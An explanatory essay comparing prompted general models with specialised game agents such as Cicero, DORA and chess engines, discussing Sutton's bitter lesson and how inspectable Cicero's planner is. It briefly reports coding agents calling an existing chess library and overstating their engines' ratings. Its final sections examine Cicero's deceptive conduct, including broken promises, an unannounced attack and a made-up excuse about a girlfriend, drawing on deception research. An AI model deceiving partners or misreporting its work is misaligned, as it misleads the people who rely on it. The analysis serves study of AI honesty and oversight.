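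Patel was impressed by schemes like this but also saw limits in the models' long-range strategy and reasoning. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) gives an example from a much longer game, Civilization VI, which models can play through CivBench's 76 text tools. In one game, a model built the strongest trade network on the map and was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns, it did not detect French culture spreading through every city. It eventually built two nuclear devices and levelled Toulouse, but France still won.

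The tools partly explain the model's poor results. A human player sees the whole map and gets notifications, but the model received only the information it requested. This is less of a problem in Diplomacy, because Duffy and colleagues' harness gives the model a full account of the board every turn.

General models have their clearest advantage in completely new games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote the rules in its own compact notation and used that to plan. Nobody could have trained a specialist on these games in advance, and nobody has trained one for Chan's map of China either.

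### What gives a specialist its lead

Google contrasts Stockfish's brute calculation with language models, which rely more on recognising patterns. Calculating millions of positions during the game can't be the whole reason specialists lead at chess, because Leela's network also chooses moves without searching ahead and is still nearly 800 points stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Specialised programs were already superhuman at poker by 2019, although bluffing and reading opponents matter a great deal in the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) names two of them, Libratus and Pluribus. Their success is a problem for the other half of the explanation, that a game's reliance on reading people is enough to take away a specialist's advantage.

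Game Arena also tested general models at two-player poker, with each model playing about 180,000 hands against the others. GPT-5.2 won an average of 46.6 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, though it would have lost at most 75 by folding every hand. None of the models played Libratus, and all of them date from February 2026 or earlier, so it isn't clear how far behind Libratus the best current models are.

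Specialised programs probably do best in games where they can practise many times and get exact feedback. The rules of chess, poker and StarCraft determine who won, so a program can learn by playing against itself. Conversation is much harder to practise this way, because no rulebook can determine whether a person would believe a particular lie, and copies of a program may learn to persuade each other in ways that wouldn't work on anyone else. This is why Meta needed its archive of human games to train Cicero. General models start with training on an enormous amount of human writing, which is a big advantage in games that depend on conversation.

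This second part has never been properly tested, because Patel's benchmark and Game Arena include no programs specialised in social deduction. Brown thought in 2022 that Cicero's approach would do well at Mafia, a close relative of Blood on the Clocktower. Such a specialist might still beat GPT-6 Astra. The benchmarks may lack one simply because prompting a general model takes much less work than building a specialist.

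Results in one game are also a poor predictor of results in another. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, another social deduction game, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first after the models had played about 31,500 games in total. It also came first at chess, but eighth out of ten at poker. GPT-5.2 won the poker contest and came fourth at chess. A model that is excellent at Blood on the Clocktower could therefore be mediocre at Diplomacy.

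Diplomacy's orders resemble chess and poker because a program can resolve them exactly, and because self-play improved Cicero's planning once Meta anchored it to human habits. General models also seem to be worse at Diplomacy's orders than at chess moves. In chess, o3 made illegal moves less than 1% of the time without a list of legal ones. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, at least 6% of o3's Diplomacy orders failed even though it had a list of legal orders. The negotiations are more like Blood on the Clocktower. Speed hardly matters in Diplomacy unless the turns are very short.

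A current frontier model would therefore probably negotiate better than Cicero but give worse orders. The orders may matter more, since Cicero's messages barely improved its results when it played against itself, and its tactics won most of its games against people.

But Cicero is much easier to beat than Leela, because chess engines are superhuman, while Cicero played about as well as a strong human. If a model's Diplomacy tactics were only as good as Gemini 4 Carbon's chess, it might still beat Cicero by conversing better.

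### When a general model writes the specialist

The StarCraft bots in McPheeters's benchmark are specialised programs, even though general models wrote them. Acher and Jézéquel (2026) tried something similar with chess in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* They had Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, write 34 engines in 17 programming languages without giving them any advice about chess. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language, including Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands.

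The best engines reached Elo ratings between 1900 and 2100. All were written in mainstream languages suited to fast programs, in which an engine typically cost $2 to $30 to build.

The models that wrote the engines play chess much worse than their best engines do. chessbenchllm rates GPT-5.4 at 1148 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1174, though Opus has played only five games. If the two rating scales matched, an engine rated 1900 would score more than 98% against either model. GPT-5.4 costs at least 91 cents a game, so an engine that costs $30 to build and almost nothing to run becomes cheaper than GPT-5.4 after about 33 games.

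However, the agents typically overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points, because they tested the engines in too few games and with too little time per move. They used these estimates to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop. This problem would be worse in Diplomacy, where detecting a five-point improvement could take hundreds of games.

A few of the agents cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing an engine. For someone who only wants to win at chess, however, calling an existing program is the sensible choice. A general model that is allowed to consult Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish. The specialised program is then used as a tool, but it still finds the winning moves, and a better language model would not improve them.

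Bhaskar and colleagues combined a specialised program and a language model more closely in Queen, a small model that plays chess and explains its moves. Leela's network processes the board, and a language model with about 3 billion parameters learns to interpret the network's internal signals and put its evaluation into words. The researchers then had Queen analyse the positions that its best candidate moves led to and combine the results into one explanation, which they trained it to produce directly. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster.

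*CHSM8* (2026) gives Queen a lower rating of 2354, based on 200 games against a weakened Stockfish. On either rating, most of Queen's strength comes from Leela's specialised network. Novaknown reports that without the network, the language model rated only 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is also weaker than the network alone, so adding the language model helps the system explain moves but makes it play worse.

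Cicero has separate parts for choosing moves and talking about them, so someone could keep its planner and replace its small dialogue model with a frontier model. If this hybrid beat both Cicero and an ordinary prompted agent, Cicero would be obsolete as a player, but its planner would still be useful.

A coding agent could also try to write a new Diplomacy planner, since Meta has published its code and the piKL algorithm. But it couldn't produce an archive of games played by humans, so it would have to reuse networks that Meta trained on such games or use a general model to predict what people would do, which might be less accurate.

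If coding agents learn to build good Diplomacy programs, specialised agents could become more common. In the earlier break-even example, a specialised agent that saved 70 cents a game needed about 6.9 million games to recover its development cost. If a coding agent could build one for $10,000 more than the cost of a harness, it would break even after about 14,000 games. Coding agents would then make large projects like Meta's obsolete, but not programs built for one game.

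Human-built StarCraft bots still beat the models easily, and the models depended on those bots for practice. In McPheeters's benchmark, the best predictor of a model's score was how many games it had played against the strongest bots in its allotted hour.

People also still build specialised programs for purposes other than winning. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) describes Chessbook-1, a program that imitates ordinary Lichess players at any chosen rating, including the mistakes they make when short of time. Stockfish can beat all of those players, but it can't replace an opponent who plays like them.

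## What the comparison says about the bitter lesson

Chess was also one of the main examples in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that has shaped how AI researchers choose their methods. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that simpler programs with more computing power keep beating those programs.

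Cicero's planner and self-play are the kind of method Sutton recommends, although its expert labels and list of forbidden phrases seem like the hand-built knowledge he warns against. The general models that might replace Cicero learned from far more human knowledge than it did.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton draws the lesson from four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build human knowledge of a problem into their programs.
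2. Doing so always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Search means examining many possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. Learning means adjusting the program using data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because both seem to keep improving with more computation, however much they already have.

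The argument depends on the falling price of computation. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of computation can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge. But in not much more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Sutton accepts that researchers could pursue both approaches, but he thinks that in practice work on one takes time away from the other, and that hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

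In 1997 a program beat the world chess champion through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, search combined with self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and the same happened in computer vision.

The bitter lesson is a historical pattern in four fields that Sutton picked himself, so it can't establish what will happen in a fifth. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The soft reading is much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a particular planner or filter is worth building today.

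### Cicero falls on both sides

Nearly every part of Cicero mixes decisions that people made by hand with something the program learned or calculated.

| Part of Cicero | What people decided | What came from learning or search |
|---|---|---|
| Intents | That a plan consists only of orders | The labels, which a network inferred |
| Nonsense filters | Which mistakes to imitate, and where to set the thresholds | The classifiers |
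| Message rules | The word lists and when to start a conversation | Almost nothing |
| Anchor policy | Which games to learn from | The imitation of human orders |
| Planner | The anchor strengths, and the separate treatment of each relationship | The choice of orders |
| Value network | The scoring rule and the description of the board | The value of each position, from self-play |

Most of the handwork in Cicero went into the language side, while most of the search and self-play went into choosing orders. Its measured strength was also mainly in the orders. In a comment on a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Cicero's authors reported that expert players thought its strategy and tactics extremely strong but saw room for improvement in the dialogue.

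Cicero's success is therefore weak evidence against Sutton. If anything, it casts doubt on his claim that built-in knowledge always helps at first, because Meta's simulations showed no such benefit from the filters. A test with people might have shown one.

The research behind Cicero also includes a small example of the bitter lesson. Earlier Diplomacy networks had a table of neighbouring provinces built into their structure. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced this with a transformer, a general-purpose design that had to learn the geography. In a two-player version of the game, the change raised the agent's Elo rating from 898 to 1041, which implies an expected score of about 70% against the old agent, with a fifth as many parameters.

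But a different piece of human knowledge helped the same program. To discover good moves, it needed to try sets of orders that its network had not proposed. Trying random combinations produced an agent rated 956. Taking a promising set of orders and changing only those of neighbouring units produced one rated 1023. The second method used the researchers' knowledge that units close together usually need to coordinate. In one position they describe, only two sets of orders would save Austria, and a random guess would find one about once in a million tries. More computation could eventually make up for the lack of such a hint, but supplying the hint took no extra computation.

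### Why self-play works for two players

Self-play is the purest example of Sutton's approach, because a program can generate as many practice games as its owner can afford. Its guarantee in two-player contests such as chess can be put exactly. If *x* is a player's strategy, *y* is the opponent's and *u* is the player's expected score, then

max over *x* of (min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)) = *v*

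The left side is the best score the player can guarantee against an opponent who always replies perfectly. Suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that guarantees *v* against every possible opponent, even though the program has played only copies of itself.

Self-play reinforcement learning is still producing results. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a program that reached first place on the one-on-one ladder of a simple online war game. It won 199 games and lost 70 against the top two human players.

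Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained the agent DORA through self-play, without any data from human games. On each turn of a practice game, one network generates possible sets of orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. The program then computes an approximate equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. It plays its part of that equilibrium and trains both networks on the result.

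DORA's developers first tried it on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Leading human players could practise against it as often as they liked before the official games. DORA still won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is the harder side.

Even here, the guarantee applies to a perfect solution, which no one can compute for a game this large. Although DORA is superhuman, a program the researchers trained solely to find its weaknesses won about 86% of games against its best version.

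### Why it fails with several partners

With seven players, the guarantee no longer holds, because doing well requires help from other players. Suppose Austria and Italy each have a unit next to an enemy province. They capture it if one attacks and the other supports the attack, and fail otherwise.

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria attacks** | Fail | Capture |
| **Austria supports** | Capture | Fail |

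"Austria always attacks" and "Italy always attacks" are equally good conventions. A program practising against copies of itself will settle on one of them, and more practice will only reinforce it. Two programs that trained separately and each chose at random would agree half the time. If a game depended on ten such conventions, they would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 attempts.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses language as the clearest example. Copies of a program that could send each other any message would almost certainly not invent English, so they would be useless partners for an English speaker. Unlimited computation would not help, because the rules of the game don't determine which language people speak.

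DORA's results in the seven-player game without messages fit this explanation. In each test, one agent played six copies of another, so an equal share was 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
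| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| A version that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| A version that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Skill alone doesn't seem to explain SearchBot's 1.1%, because if DORA were simply the better player, it should also have beaten six SearchBots easily, and it didn't. The two training runs are stronger evidence of this, since they used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each run's agent did badly among copies of the other. The two agents had apparently learned different conventions.

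*Lecture 06* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by Noam Brown of the Cicero team, records his view that people's intuitions about self-play fit Go and chess too closely. The notes suggest a different goal, the best response to a population. In the notation of Cicero's planner, the agent chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

the average of *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) over the groups of opponents π₋ᵢ that it will really meet

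A program can approach the two-player solution using only the rules. To find the best response to a population, it also needs information about the people in it, which it can get only by observing or playing with them.

### Diplodocus keeps the human games

Meta's solution was Diplodocus, which trains with the same human-regularised self-play as Cicero. Four agents each played 50 games without messages, with one agent facing six people in each game. The players knew that every game included a program, but not which power it controlled.

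| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score (± one standard error) | Elo rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of human play | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Against people, DORA scored close to an equal share, like an average player. Diplodocus-High scored about twice as much, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be luck, so the tournament is stronger evidence for the value of human data than for Diplodocus's particular way of using it.

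Human data had to keep constraining the program during self-play, not just give it a good start. In a separate test against a mix of programs, an agent that started with human games and then trained through unconstrained self-play scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. That agent also got worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

Even with the constraint, Diplodocus departed from human play. Markus Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. That left Germany badly exposed to France, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. Zijlstra still finds the full opening too risky to copy.

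Much of this is compatible with Sutton's argument. He warns against building in simple ways of thinking about the world, and lists "multiple agents" among his examples. A network that learns human habits from thousands of games is not a simple theory of other players, though the penalty is closer to one because it is based on the assumption that people weigh habit against gain according to a formula. Diplodocus needed both, but it relied more on the learned network.

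### Whether prompted models confirm the lesson

There is a strong initial case that general models have made specialised game agents obsolete. They now play Diplomacy, chess and Blood on the Clocktower without anyone designing an agent for each game, and they improve with each new release. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains that researchers call an idea "bitter lesson pilled" if it benefits from added computation without extra work. A prompted Diplomacy agent fits that description almost exactly, since its owner can improve it by changing the model name.

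However, Sutton's lesson is about general methods, and a general method can produce a narrow program. DORA plays only Diplomacy, but its training relies on search and self-play. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar point about MuZero, a Google DeepMind method that trained a separate program for each game. Sutton replied that the idea was totally general and that its creators hadn't been aiming for a single agent. By that standard, a general model's victory over Cicero wouldn't confirm the lesson merely because Cicero plays one game. The chess engines' victories over general models don't refute it either, since the engines rely heavily on search.

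The amount of human data is a more serious objection. Meta's archive contained 12.9 million messages, or about 260 million tokens if they averaged 20 tokens each. Patel says general models learn from trillions of tokens, and one trillion is nearly 4,000 times as many. The real difference is smaller, because Cicero's language model also started with general internet text. Still, replacing Cicero with a general model removes expert labels and filters but adds much more human writing.

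Sutton doesn't claim language models as a victory for the bitter lesson. In Patel's interview, he called it an interesting question whether they are a case of it, because they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next method relying on human knowledge to be surpassed. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports a harsher version of his view, that the models' knowledge is built in at design time instead of learned. By 2026 he was more guarded about the outcome, telling a lecture audience that "we just have to see" whether something will supersede them (The Tech, 2026). He also has a stake in the answer, because he cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience (Sequoia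 Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

This standard is stricter than the one in Sutton's 2019 essay, which praised speech recognition systems for relying less on human knowledge while learning from huge training sets of human speech. General models and Cicero's imitation networks both learn from human examples, so either both pass or both fail, depending on whether that counts as building in human knowledge. If it does, general models fail on a much larger scale. Either way, the only advantage general models have in this comparison is that their designers needed to know less about Diplomacy.

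Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience later. Sutton agreed this was possible but said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach. He pointed out that AlphaZero, the successor to the Go program AlphaGo, improved by dropping human knowledge altogether.

Diplomacy is an awkward case for Sutton's argument. DORA trained without human games and was an average player among people, while Diplodocus trained with them and came first. An agent could in principle learn human conventions by playing thousands of games with people, but at several hours a game that would be very slow.

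Others have defended human data on more general grounds. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy accepted much of the criticism, including that human bias enters language models at every stage. But he doubted the analogy with AlphaZero, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. He also rejected animals as proof that pure trial and error works. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises the argument, which is that evolution has already produced much of an animal's ability before it is born.

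Patel later compared human data to fossil fuels, whose limited supply did not make them a dead end. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he argued that imitation can help a model learn from real results, and predicted that the successors to language models would probably follow Sutton's vision. Rogers goes further and argues that language unavoidably depends on human knowledge, so games are a poor guide to it. In full-press Diplomacy, for example, orders follow fixed rules, but the meaning of messages depends on how people use English.

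### Structure and training come back

The other objection is that prompted agents still rely on hand-built structure. Duffy and colleagues' harness works out routes and possible supporters, and its most effective prompts gave small models exact instructions for attacking. This is still human knowledge of Diplomacy, even though it is supplied as text.

If the bitter lesson applies to harnesses, stronger models should need less help from them. The evidence so far is mixed, since GPT-5 needed aggressive prompts and the older Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

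Some developers have gone back to training on the game. Good Start Labs trained *Diplomacy RL*, an add-on for the general model Qwen3-235B, to play France through reinforcement learning against six copies of Grok 4 Fast. This stage used no human Diplomacy games. The approach is close to Patel's proposal to start with a language model and then have it learn from experience. *DipLLM* took a related approach with help from Cicero's planning algorithm.

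Training against language models carries the same risk as DORA's self-play. An agent trained against six copies of Grok may learn conventions that work only with Grok. Starting from a model of human language should help, but Meta's agent that started from human play still drifted away from it when nothing in training kept it close.

### What Noam Brown thinks now

Brown left Meta for OpenAI, where he worked on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. He was already interested in the power of extra computation at the moment of decision before he moved. Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from a few months after Cicero's release, lists it as a main subject.

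In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown traces the idea to poker. In 2015 his team's program lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. The team greatly improved planning during play in its next program, which beat top professionals in 2017. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu notes that Brown draws a parallel with reasoning models, which also improve by spending more computation on each decision. Brown's last slide quotes Sutton's essay.

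In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown said that the quality of the language model had held Cicero back. Cicero occasionally denied having said something that the other player could see by scrolling up. He also said that he had first approached Diplomacy like poker, looking for a strategy that no opponent could exploit, and found that it didn't work. An agent should instead adapt to the other players, he said, just as it should speak French at a table of French speakers.

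Brown's views on structure have changed more. He used to think a program obviously needed an explicit model of the other players, like the one in Cicero's planner. He now thinks sufficiently capable models develop an understanding of other agents on their own as they grow. He called harnesses a crutch and said "the ideal harness is no harness". Before reasoning models existed, developers built elaborate systems that called an ordinary model many times to make it reason. Brown said reasoning models made these systems unnecessary and sometimes harmful. He advised developers not to work for six months on something that a better model might make useless in the next six.

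These opinions deserve weight because Brown knows both kinds of system unusually well and won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2025. But he was working for a company that sells general models, and he hadn't tested OpenAI's reasoning models on Diplomacy. As far as he knew, language models were not yet doing very well at it. He changed his mind because of progress in language models generally, not because he had seen one outplay Cicero.

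Brown has not dismissed all of Cicero's methods, either. He said that if he had not switched to general reasoning, he would probably have used the team's techniques for adapting to other players to build better poker programs. His 2026 slides also mention scaffolds (the software around a model) that keep a model working for days or weeks. Scaffolds may still be a crutch, but people were evidently using them a year later.

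### The language side and the planner

The evidence suggests that nobody building a Diplomacy agent today should hand-build its language side as Meta did. Experts put a great deal of work into filters to compensate for a small model's mistakes, and a larger model makes fewer of those mistakes. Brown's account supports this. But nobody has put a frontier model into Cicero and removed the filters, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Checking that a message fits the plan may also remain useful, because even a fluent model can describe the wrong plan.

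Planning modules may still be worth building in some cases. Search is one of the two methods that Sutton recommends, and Cicero's planner was its strongest part. Reasoning models also plan, but they do it in text, inside the model. The choice is between planning this way and using a separate program to examine positions systematically.

A separate planner can calculate exactly what a set of orders will do, which general models still struggle with, and it can compare thousands of combinations with little compute. Its weak points are the assumptions that people put into it, such as a list of anchor strengths and a rule that a plan contains only orders. A stronger general model might replace these with better judgements about each opponent while leaving the calculation to the planner. Brown did not object to giving a model a tool that checks whether a move is legal.

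One match between an agent with a planner and an agent without one wouldn't settle the matter, because Sutton's claim is about what happens as computation grows. Brown's slides recommend measuring scores against the computation or time used, and the same approach would work here. Researchers could give one frontier model increasing amounts of computation per turn, with and without a planner, and calculate

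advantage at budget *c* = (score with the planner at *c*) − (score without it at *c*)

The two versions should have the same total computing budget, including the planner's share. If the planner's advantage is large at small *c* but disappears as *c* grows, the planner is a temporary aid, as Sutton would expect. If the advantage holds steady or grows, the planner is making good use of the extra computation and is the kind of method Sutton favours.

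Faster programming could also change whether specialised systems are worth building. Part of Sutton's argument is that researchers have limited time, so work on special-purpose knowledge takes time away from improving general methods. Patel asked him whether that would still matter once millions of AI researchers could build custom solutions. Sutton was unpersuaded and asked why anyone would bring in another agent's expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. One practical reason to do so in Diplomacy is that if a coding agent can write a planner in an afternoon, the planner may be worth having even if it is only useful until the next model comes out.

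## Whether Cicero is easier to inspect than a general model

A separate planner may also be worth keeping because a researcher can read its plans and compare them with what the agent tells other players.

### What "inspectable" means

An agent is inspectable if an observer can read its reasons for an action from its internal parts and check them against what it does. The agent must contain something readable, such as a plan, and that plan must produce the action, because a plan the agent ignores doesn't explain what it does.

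One way to test whether Cicero's messages depend on its plan is to change the plan and see whether the messages change. Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero's dialogue model three different plans for England in the same position. The model asked France for support when the plan was to take Belgium, and offered support when the plan was to help France take it. Cicero's orders don't need this test because Cicero submits the last plan it made.

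An inspectable agent can still lie, but its records would show the lie. It can also be unpredictable, making moves that surprise people but make sense once they read the planner's figures. A program can be predictable without being inspectable, for example if it always plays the same opening and nobody knows why.

Researchers also try to interpret neural networks by working out what individual neurons compute. Cicero's plans are readable without this analysis because its engineers made the parts of the program exchange orders in Diplomacy notation.

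### What an observer can read

Each time Cicero prepares a message, someone running it can record:

- **The options.** The planner considers up to 35 sets of orders for each player, with an estimate of how likely a human would be to choose each one.
- **The predictions.** For every opponent, the planner calculates how likely each set of orders is once it has allowed for what that player stands to gain.
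- **The expected scores.** The planner estimates how well Cicero's own plan would do against each set of orders that the recipient might give.
- **The intent.** Besides the orders for the current turn, it includes a rough continuation into the next one.
- **The rejected messages.** Each discarded draft has a filter that rejected it and, in most cases, a score that fell on the wrong side of a threshold. The check for contradictions with the plan rejected about 19% of drafts in Cicero's league games.

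Bakhtin and colleagues published an example of how the predictions affect Cicero's moves. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and offers a truce. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, the planner predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and Cicero pulls back its fleet. If England refuses, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack, and Cicero's fleet attacks Edinburgh. In a third version, England accepts but asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would expose it to attack.

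An observer can also reconstruct why Cicero preferred one set of its own orders to another. It chooses the orders *a* with the highest total of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score and τ(*a*) is the probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversations. The second term slightly favours orders that fit what Cicero has told people.

This information is available in practice. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 2,632 of Cicero's intents during their 24 games with people.

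### A promise followed by an attack

An invented example shows what these records can add to a transcript. Cicero is playing France and has armies in Burgundy and Picardy. England has an army in Belgium, which borders both, and a fleet in the North Sea that can support it. Cicero can support the English army from Burgundy, or attack Belgium from Picardy with support from Burgundy.

At first the attack looks unpromising, because the English fleet would probably make it two against two. The planner ranks supporting England higher, so Cicero promises that support. England thanks Cicero and says its fleet is now free to sail to Denmark. The planner then runs again.

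| Moment | Option | Expected score | Human probability | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | Support England | 0.205 | 50% | **0.203** |
| | Attack Belgium | 0.200 | 5% | 0.191 |
| After England's reply | Support England | 0.205 | 60% | 0.203 |
| | Attack Belgium | 0.230 | 2% | **0.218** |

The promise has made an attack less typical of human play, but the penalty for that is smaller than the expected gain in score, so Cicero's intent changes to an attack. Cicero drafts more messages to England, but the filters reject them and it sends nothing. When the players reveal their orders, the French army takes Belgium.

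To England this looks like a trap. The intents show that Cicero planned to keep its promise when it made it, then changed its plan in response to England's message. If Cicero had already intended to attack, the promise would have been a lie that got past the filters. This is possible because the contradiction check missed about a third of contradictions in Meta's test. The messages and orders would be the same in both cases, so England could not tell from the transcript which had happened. But the intents also show that Cicero changed its plan while there was still time to warn England, and it sent no warning.

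### What stays opaque

The planner's records don't show why the attack is worth 0.230. That number comes from the value network, which produces scores without reasons. A researcher can experiment by changing the position and seeing how the scores change, but this doesn't provide a record of the network's reasoning.

This matters because the planner works out orders for only one turn and relies on the value network for everything after that. Suppose the network has learned from self-play that befriending a neighbour for two years and then attacking works well. That strategy would appear only as slightly higher scores for positions in which the neighbour trusts Cicero enough to leave a border open, and no intent would include the eventual attack.

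Markus Zijlstra describes something like this in *AI Finds A Way*, from a game without messages in which Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres, then repeatedly ordered support for Austrian units when this had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and became less guarded, and Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack. The support orders were genuine, so comparing Diplodocus's planned orders with its actual orders would have revealed nothing suspicious until the attack.

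Cicero's promises about later turns are also hard to check, because a network that imitates people fills in the part of the intent that covers those turns. When Cicero offers to help someone next year, its records contain a guess at what a human would do then rather than a decision to help.

The dialogue model's choice of words is opaque too. An intent contains orders but no reasons, so the dialogue model supplies any reason Cicero gives in a message. An essay in Communications of the ACM fairly describes Cicero as "a collection of highly complex, interacting algorithms". The information passed between those algorithms is readable, but tracing a strange message to its source could still mean checking several networks.

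### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and team member Mike Lewis said publicly that it would never intentionally backstab. In *AI Deception* (2023; published in *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts and concluded that both statements were wrong.

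"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. The definition doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or intentions. Behaviour counts as deceptive if people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human. The paper's main examples are quite different, and Cicero's internal records would help with some more than others.

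| What Cicero did | What its records could show |
|---|---|
| As France, discussed invading the North Sea with Germany, promised England to defend it there, then told Germany to go ahead | Whether it planned to defend England when it made the promise |
| As France, agreed a demilitarised zone with England, then proposed that Germany join an attack on England | When the plan changed, but not whether there was ever a plan to respect the zone in later turns |
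| As Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, then said it had expected Russia to attack first | Whether the planner had predicted a Russian attack |
| Explained a ten-minute technical failure by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend | Nothing about a motive, since intents contain only orders |

Meta defended Cicero before this criticism appeared. In December 2022 the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. When the criticism reached the newspapers in 2024, Meta replied only that it had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy.

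The North Sea case is the hardest to explain as a change of mind. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind about helping England, because it made the promise only after planning the invasion with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the plan could technically have changed after every message, since Cicero recalculates it each time, but rejects this as an excuse. A person who changes plans for a good reason would normally warn anyone relying on the old ones, and Cicero didn't. The post argues that the effect on England matters more than what happened inside the program.

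The intents from that game would show which explanation is correct. If Cicero planned to defend England when it made the promise, the plan changed twice within one negotiation. If it already planned to help Germany, the dialogue model produced a message that contradicted the plan, and the filters failed to block it. A third possibility is that Cicero was using different plans when writing to Germany and to England, because each of its conversations ran on a separate machine.

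Park and colleagues worked from the transcripts, which aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. According to *diplomacy cicero*, the page for the released code, Meta published data and visualisations of the games but included only the conversations with players who consented. Rerunning the planner on a game with missing conversations might produce different predictions, and therefore different plans.

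The girlfriend message has a simpler explanation, which is that Cicero's dialogue model learned from people who had phones and partners. The team had compiled a list of banned phrases to stop it inventing a personal life, but this message got through. It was false and may have made the other player more trusting, but no part of Cicero planned it. Meta's researchers caused the larger false belief, that Cicero was a person, by choosing not to tell players which games included an AI. They did this partly to see whether Cicero could pass as human.

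Isolated examples can't show how often Cicero misled people. Missoula Current quotes Park as saying that Meta's AI had "learned to be a master of deception". That is hard to reconcile with Wongkamjan and colleagues' finding that Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, even when those people were writing to Cicero.

But their software looked only for specific moves and checked no further back than the previous message. It couldn't detect a false offer of an alliance, and it would probably have missed a scheme spread over several conversations, like the one in the North Sea. It also compared messages with final orders, not with the sender's plan when the message was written, so it counted honest changes of mind as broken commitments.

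Players' suspicions are even less reliable. In those games, people suspected that 162 messages from other people were lies, but only five were.

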